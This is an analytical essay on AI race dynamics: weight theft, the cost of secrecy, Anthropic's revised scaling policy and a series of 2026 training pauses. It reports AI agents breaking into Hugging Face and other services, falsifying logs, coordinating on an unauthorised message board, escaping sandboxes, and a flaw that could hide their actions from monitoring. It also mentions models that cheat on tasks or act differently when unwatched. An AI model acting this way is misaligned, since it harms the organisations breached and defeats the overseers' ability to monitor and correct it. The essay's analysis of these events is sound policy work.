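A false alarm about theft is as dangerous as a real theft that the leader discovers. A theft the leader doesn't discover is less dangerous, though the leader then loses the race.

The leading state will usually be unsure whether a rival has stolen its secrets. Suppose it puts the chance at 50 per cent. If it keeps its safety at 0.6, it has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster but wins only if there was no theft, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it cuts its safety to 0.15, it is certain to win but has only a 15 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.15. It should therefore keep its precautions unless it is more than 75 per cent sure of the theft. A government that insisted on certain victory would cut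 them on a much weaker suspicion, so doubt about theft is most dangerous when leaders regard any chance of defeat as intolerable.

The model also leaves out the difference between weights and methods. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a laggard that can gamble, a state can use a technology more safely if it understands more than the technology requires. Stolen weights do the opposite, because they give a state a system more advanced than it could have built. In the earlier example, a laggard with enmity of 0.3 waited because waiting was worth −0.3, while a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster was worth −0.35. If a stolen model raised its chance of winning to 50 per cent without making the system safer, the gamble would be worth −0.2 − (0.3 × 0.3) = −0.29, and the laggard would take it. Stolen safety research could have the reverse effect.

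### Copies without safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. RAND notes that someone who holds the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. A thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The weights do not come with the developer's test results, so the thief may not know that the model cheats on certain tasks or behaves differently when it detects no monitoring.

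More holders also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each holder of a dangerous model independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it in a year, four holders would create a combined risk of about 19 per cent. If the original developer found a serious fault and shut down its copy, the other three would keep running.

The risk of theft weakens the case for Amodei's proposal to use a lead for safety work. A company can hold back a new model for six months of testing, but if a rival steals it in the first month, the delay doesn't protect anyone from the rival's copy. A company therefore needs good security before it begins a long pause.

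### What secrecy costs

Security also has drawbacks for safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly advise dividing work into compartments, so that each employee knows only part of it. If each person who knows a compact secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 39 per cent when 500 people know it and about 5 per cent when 50 do.

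Those 450 people can no longer notice if something is wrong. A researcher who sees only a fragment of a project may not realise it is dangerous, and would have little to tell a verifier or a journalist. According to the RAND report, security at the two highest levels of protection is likely to limit researchers' travel and communication, which would also make it harder for them to work on safety with people elsewhere.

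Outside evaluators need not add much risk. If they were as trustworthy as the staff, adding 20 of them to the group of 50 would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 5 per cent to 7 per cent. A government worried about spies might still exclude them, because it would take the blame for a leak but might never learn of a fault the evaluators would have found.

Fear of spies can also end cooperation between allies. In 1946 Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, was exposed for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. The case helped harden opinion in Congress, which passed a law cutting Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain then built a bomb by itself. Democracies that tried to agree on a common pace for AI, as Amodei wants, would have to share information about their most advanced systems, and a single spy scandal could end that sharing.

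### When leaks make the race safer

Leaks are dangerous, but they also make it harder for anyone to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a huge lead is unlikely if competitors can always catch up by stealing weights and have the skill to use and improve them. Rendall and colleagues similarly report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Poor security therefore gives some protection against the outcome some people fear most, which is a single country, or a few people within it, ruling everyone else.

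Stealing a rival's model gives a state only limited insurance against falling behind. If the rival has 16 times as many chips, it can run a million copies of the model while the thief runs about 60,000. The stolen copy also becomes outdated as the rival improves its own. If capability doubles every four months, a copy three months old has about 60 per cent of the ability of the newest model. If AI did the research and progress became ten times as fast, even a one-month-old copy would have less than a fifth of that ability. Theft therefore gives the least protection during a sudden breakthrough, when a decisive strategic advantage is most likely.

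Leaks can also make a preventive attack less tempting. In the example based on Fearon's work, a state with an even chance of winning today attacks if it expects its rival's chance of victory to rise above about 57 per cent. If stolen secrets kept the rival's chance to 55 per cent, the state would have no reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that better security can make an attack more tempting.

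But theft also turns the leader into the declining state. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today and expects leaks to reduce this to 50 per cent next year. With the other numbers unchanged, war now is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to the leader and peace is worth at most 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so the leader would rather fight before its secrets leak. Some Americans reasoned like this after the Soviet bomb test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned him, and the United States had not attacked during its four years of nuclear monopoly either, so the numerical example probably overstates the likelihood of war.

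Which of these motives is stronger depends mostly on timing. If a theft has already brought the two sides level, the leader no longer has a lead to protect by attacking. A slow leak that the leader can see but not stop is more dangerous, because it gives the leader a reason to attack and time to prepare.

Spies can ease tensions by reporting accurately on a rival. In November 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear attack, Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported that he saw no preparations for war. Historians disagree about how close the Soviet leadership came to panic. A public assurance from NATO would have carried less weight, because NATO would have given the same one before a real attack. A Chinese agent inside an American AI company could report that the company was building commercial products and had no secret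 superintelligence. But if the agent reported that a breakthrough was near, Beijing might act on that report.

Leaks should do more good than harm when a decisive advantage is realistically possible, progress is slow enough for a copy to stay useful, and the thief is careful with what it steals. If no state can gain such an advantage, there is no monopoly to prevent, and leaks mainly shorten the time for testing and spread unguarded copies. Leaks should also do more harm than good when the leader has just enough of a lead to be careful and would have used it to do so.

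A leader in the race could guard its weights but publish what it knows about controlling AI, which rivals would not learn by stealing the weights. But knowledge about control is hard to separate from knowledge that gives a competitive advantage, as reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Researchers interested in safety helped to develop the method and published it in 2017 as a way to make AI do what people want. Five years later, it helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success.

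## Does competition in fact lead developers and governments to cut safety?

The race models predict that a developer with a close rival will give up precautions it would otherwise have taken. In a clear example, a developer or government would drop or shorten a safeguard and name a rival as the reason, and there would be good grounds for thinking it would have kept the safeguard without that rival.

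It is hard to show that competition caused a cut in safety work. A company that shortens its testing from eight weeks to four may be hurrying, or it may have found a faster way to run the same tests. Stated reasons can also mislead, since a manager can blame competitors for a cut he wanted to make anyway, and a company that is hurrying has little reason to admit it. Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone with only one AI company, so the best comparison is usually between the same developer's behaviour at different times.

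### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best documented example is from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes earlier wording that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

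Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) withdrew that commitment, citing competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

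The new policy makes three promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
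| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic currently counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Its promise to delay while ahead holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the rule in the 2013 race model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in the race model.

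Anthropic also added some safeguards. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of the reports. If it wants to go ahead partly because other companies would create similar risks anyway, the report must compare its models and precautions with theirs. If that is a major reason, the company's board and a separate trust must approve the report. These reports could eventually provide better evidence about the effects of competition than anything available now.

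Anthropic might have loosened the policy even without competitors. It had found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid, and it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. It had also kept the pledge through 2025, when it already had strong competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A critic replied on the website LessWrong that the old policy was plainly unconditional and that making it conditional was a "massive" change.

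The critic seems right about the size of the change. A promise to stop regardless of what others do matters most when others don't stop, and Anthropic no longer makes that promise. It is less clear that competition had made Anthropic's models more dangerous, since by its own account nobody had yet put it in the position it feared.

### China as a reason not to regulate

American officials have cited competition with China to argue against new rules. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel for AI incidents in September 2026, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

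He gave another reason besides rivalry that same month, saying that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI. A government that dislikes regulation in general might also have opposed AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Competition with China makes that position easier to defend, but nobody can tell how much difference it makes.

China's rejection of Amodei's call for a slowdown is weaker evidence. The plan Beijing rejected would also have kept advanced chips out of China, and rejecting it did not remove any Chinese safeguard. Since 2023 China has required developers to register public chatbots and assess their security. This shows that a government can regulate AI while competing in it, but the rules are largely about what chatbots say, including about politics, so they don't show how much care Chinese developers take to keep control of their most capable systems.

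### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test, Trinity, is a well-known case of scientists facing a possible catastrophe during a race. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found reasons to think this could not happen, and the work continued.

For such a fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even on extravagant assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses. At the worst temperature, far hotter than any bomb then planned could make the air, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. They thought more work was highly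 desirable, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

The physicists did not cut safety work here in any obvious way. They took the danger seriously, checked it and got the right answer, and a long delay would have added little unless someone could have done better experiments. But they worked in secret and relied on their own judgement, and such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

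The timing of Trinity is better evidence that haste affected safety. The project's chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, recommended 18 to 21 July 1945 as the best dates. The test went ahead on 16 July, despite thunderstorms, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Officials delayed it about an hour and a half to let the rain pass. They did not warn people living nearby, and fallout drifted over farms and ranches.

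The war with Japan and the coming negotiations with the Soviet Union can explain the date, but fear of a German bomb cannot, because Germany had surrendered in May. The government accepted worse weather to gain a few days before a meeting with a rival, even though no rival was close to a bomb. Diplomatic deadlines can therefore create pressure even when a state has a long lead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

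Competition does not always override safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a close race in 2026, but both voluntarily stopped training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. They were supposed to be in a safety exercise. They also breached four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI traced the activity to an internal research model that it had never intended to release. It had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate in many of their training environments.

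METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Its staff investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to the board for months and noticed only after the attack.

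OpenAI reported that its models also attacked a real website while the security company Irregular was testing them, because the site's address matched that of a fictional target and the test was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | For how long |
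|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
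| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

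On 22 October METR and Redwood described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that neither had verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

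In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to keep reliably to its authorised tasks in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported. The decision may have hurt OpenAI commercially more than the 11 days did, because customers would have paid for the model, although OpenAI had begun selling an earlier Astra model only weeks before.

### What the pauses cost

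OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives few figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the billions a leading developer spends on data centres.

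OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more over time. Automated detectors now look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

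With that overhead, the same chips can do about 83 per cent as much work. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, losing 17 per cent of the work on every chip would set a company back by a little under a month. The actual delay should be shorter, because the overhead applies only to monitored work. That delay would be noticeable in a race between American companies but modest for a country seven months ahead.

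Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to all training in which models could use tools. The race models would predict such a gap. But OpenAI has not said that competition was the reason, and it may have misjudged where the danger was, so the incident does not establish that competition weakened its safeguards.

### Restraint, or a lead to spare

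Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest of these decisions to reconcile with the view that companies always race. No break-in prompted it, and OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, which means getting its AI to reliably do what people intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

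If Anthropic led its nearest American competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was at the forefront of AI development. The 2013 model predicts that a leader will use part of its lead for safety, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same if it were level with a competitor or behind.

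OpenAI's pauses are a little harder to attribute to a comfortable lead, since American companies are so closely matched. But the pauses were short, and each came after OpenAI discovered that it could not contain its own agents. A company in that position has selfish reasons to stop. Its agents might next attack a customer or damage its own network, and the repairs also protect its secrets from thieves. The pauses show that companies will stop to fix an obvious failure, but not that they will stop because a danger seems likely.

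The companies also had no agreement to pause together. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training in August, which may have made the decision easier for each, but nothing suggests that either had waited for the other. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied by January. An extension after a competitor had caught up would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay.

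Meanwhile, AI development has continued to speed up. WPXI reports that METR, which looked at Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model.

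To help slow this acceleration, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make its successors more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait is an experiment, and two weeks would do little to slow a company whose previous model can continue the research.

The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Amodei gave an older example of the first kind in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, where he said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The six months were a delay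 in releasing a finished product, while the six weeks now are a delay in training, so the difference is little evidence of whether competition has made Anthropic less patient.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Many people at these companies say they would rather go more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the letter naive about China and an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour, and asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

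One possible answer to that last question, based on the race models, is that a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down but still carry on while the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a report that reasons similarly. It argues that a single laboratory that paused would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should pause together and verify the pause. If this explanation is right, the letter is better evidence that people in the industry feel competitive pressure than that they can resist it.

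On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Competitors can evidently agree in public on a common standard, but they have not yet shown that they will keep to one when that means giving up a release. The accord also does not limit how fast they develop AI.

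Competition might also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices help a company recruit. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. The use of outside evaluators may be an example, since the White House accord called for steps like those Anthropic had already promised.

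This seems plausible for practices that job applicants and customers can see and that take little time. It is less likely to work for a long delay, which loses customers and bores ambitious engineers. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience running a company that benefits when people believe this account. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay, so investors did not punish its caution, but a single day's trading in a newly listed company is very weak evidence.

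### Rival companies and rival states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies. Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of "other frontier AI developers", and its nearest competitors are American. A law that applied equally to all of them could remove much of that pressure, since no American company would fall behind another by obeying it. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development, and to let individual US states go further.

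Such a law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei himself thinks that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Competition between states may therefore harm safety mostly indirectly, by giving Washington a reason not to restrain competition between American companies. If those companies are three months apart and China is nine months behind, a rule making them all wait three months would still leave every one of them ahead of China. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes even such a rule harder to pass.

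According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates talks on cooperation. It also gives each government a reason to tolerate risks at home, although no public document shows an American or Chinese official shortening a safety test because of the other country.

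### Programmes that publish nothing

The public knows about OpenAI's failures because Hugging Face detected an attack, OpenAI published an account of it and METR was allowed to investigate. Armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely allow such disclosures or outside investigations. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would encourage states to automate more of their military decisions, including some about nuclear weapons, and that weaker states might be the most tempted. Nobody outside a few governments knows whether any state has already cut back on testing to automate such decisions.

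Little is publicly known about how Chinese developers test and contain their unreleased models either. A lack of reported break-ins might mean that Chinese AI agents have behaved well, that they are less capable, or that nobody has noticed or disclosed what they did. OpenAI took months to notice its agents' message board. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other, each would need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

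Rivalry may do the most harm to safety in secret military programmes. In October 1960 the Soviet Union was hurrying to test the R-16, a missile meant to replace its slow and expensive first model. Engineers found faults in the rocket after it had been fuelled. Draining it would have been safer but would have delayed the test by weeks. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted the launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, and had the crew repair the fuelled rocket on the pad. An engine ignited, and the explosion killed Nedelin and dozens of others.

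A wish to please Khrushchev probably contributed to the haste as much as fear of the United States did. Still, the commanders knew about a safeguard and skipped it to save time in an arms race. That is closer to what the race models describe than anything yet public about AI. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the government did not admit the truth until 1989.
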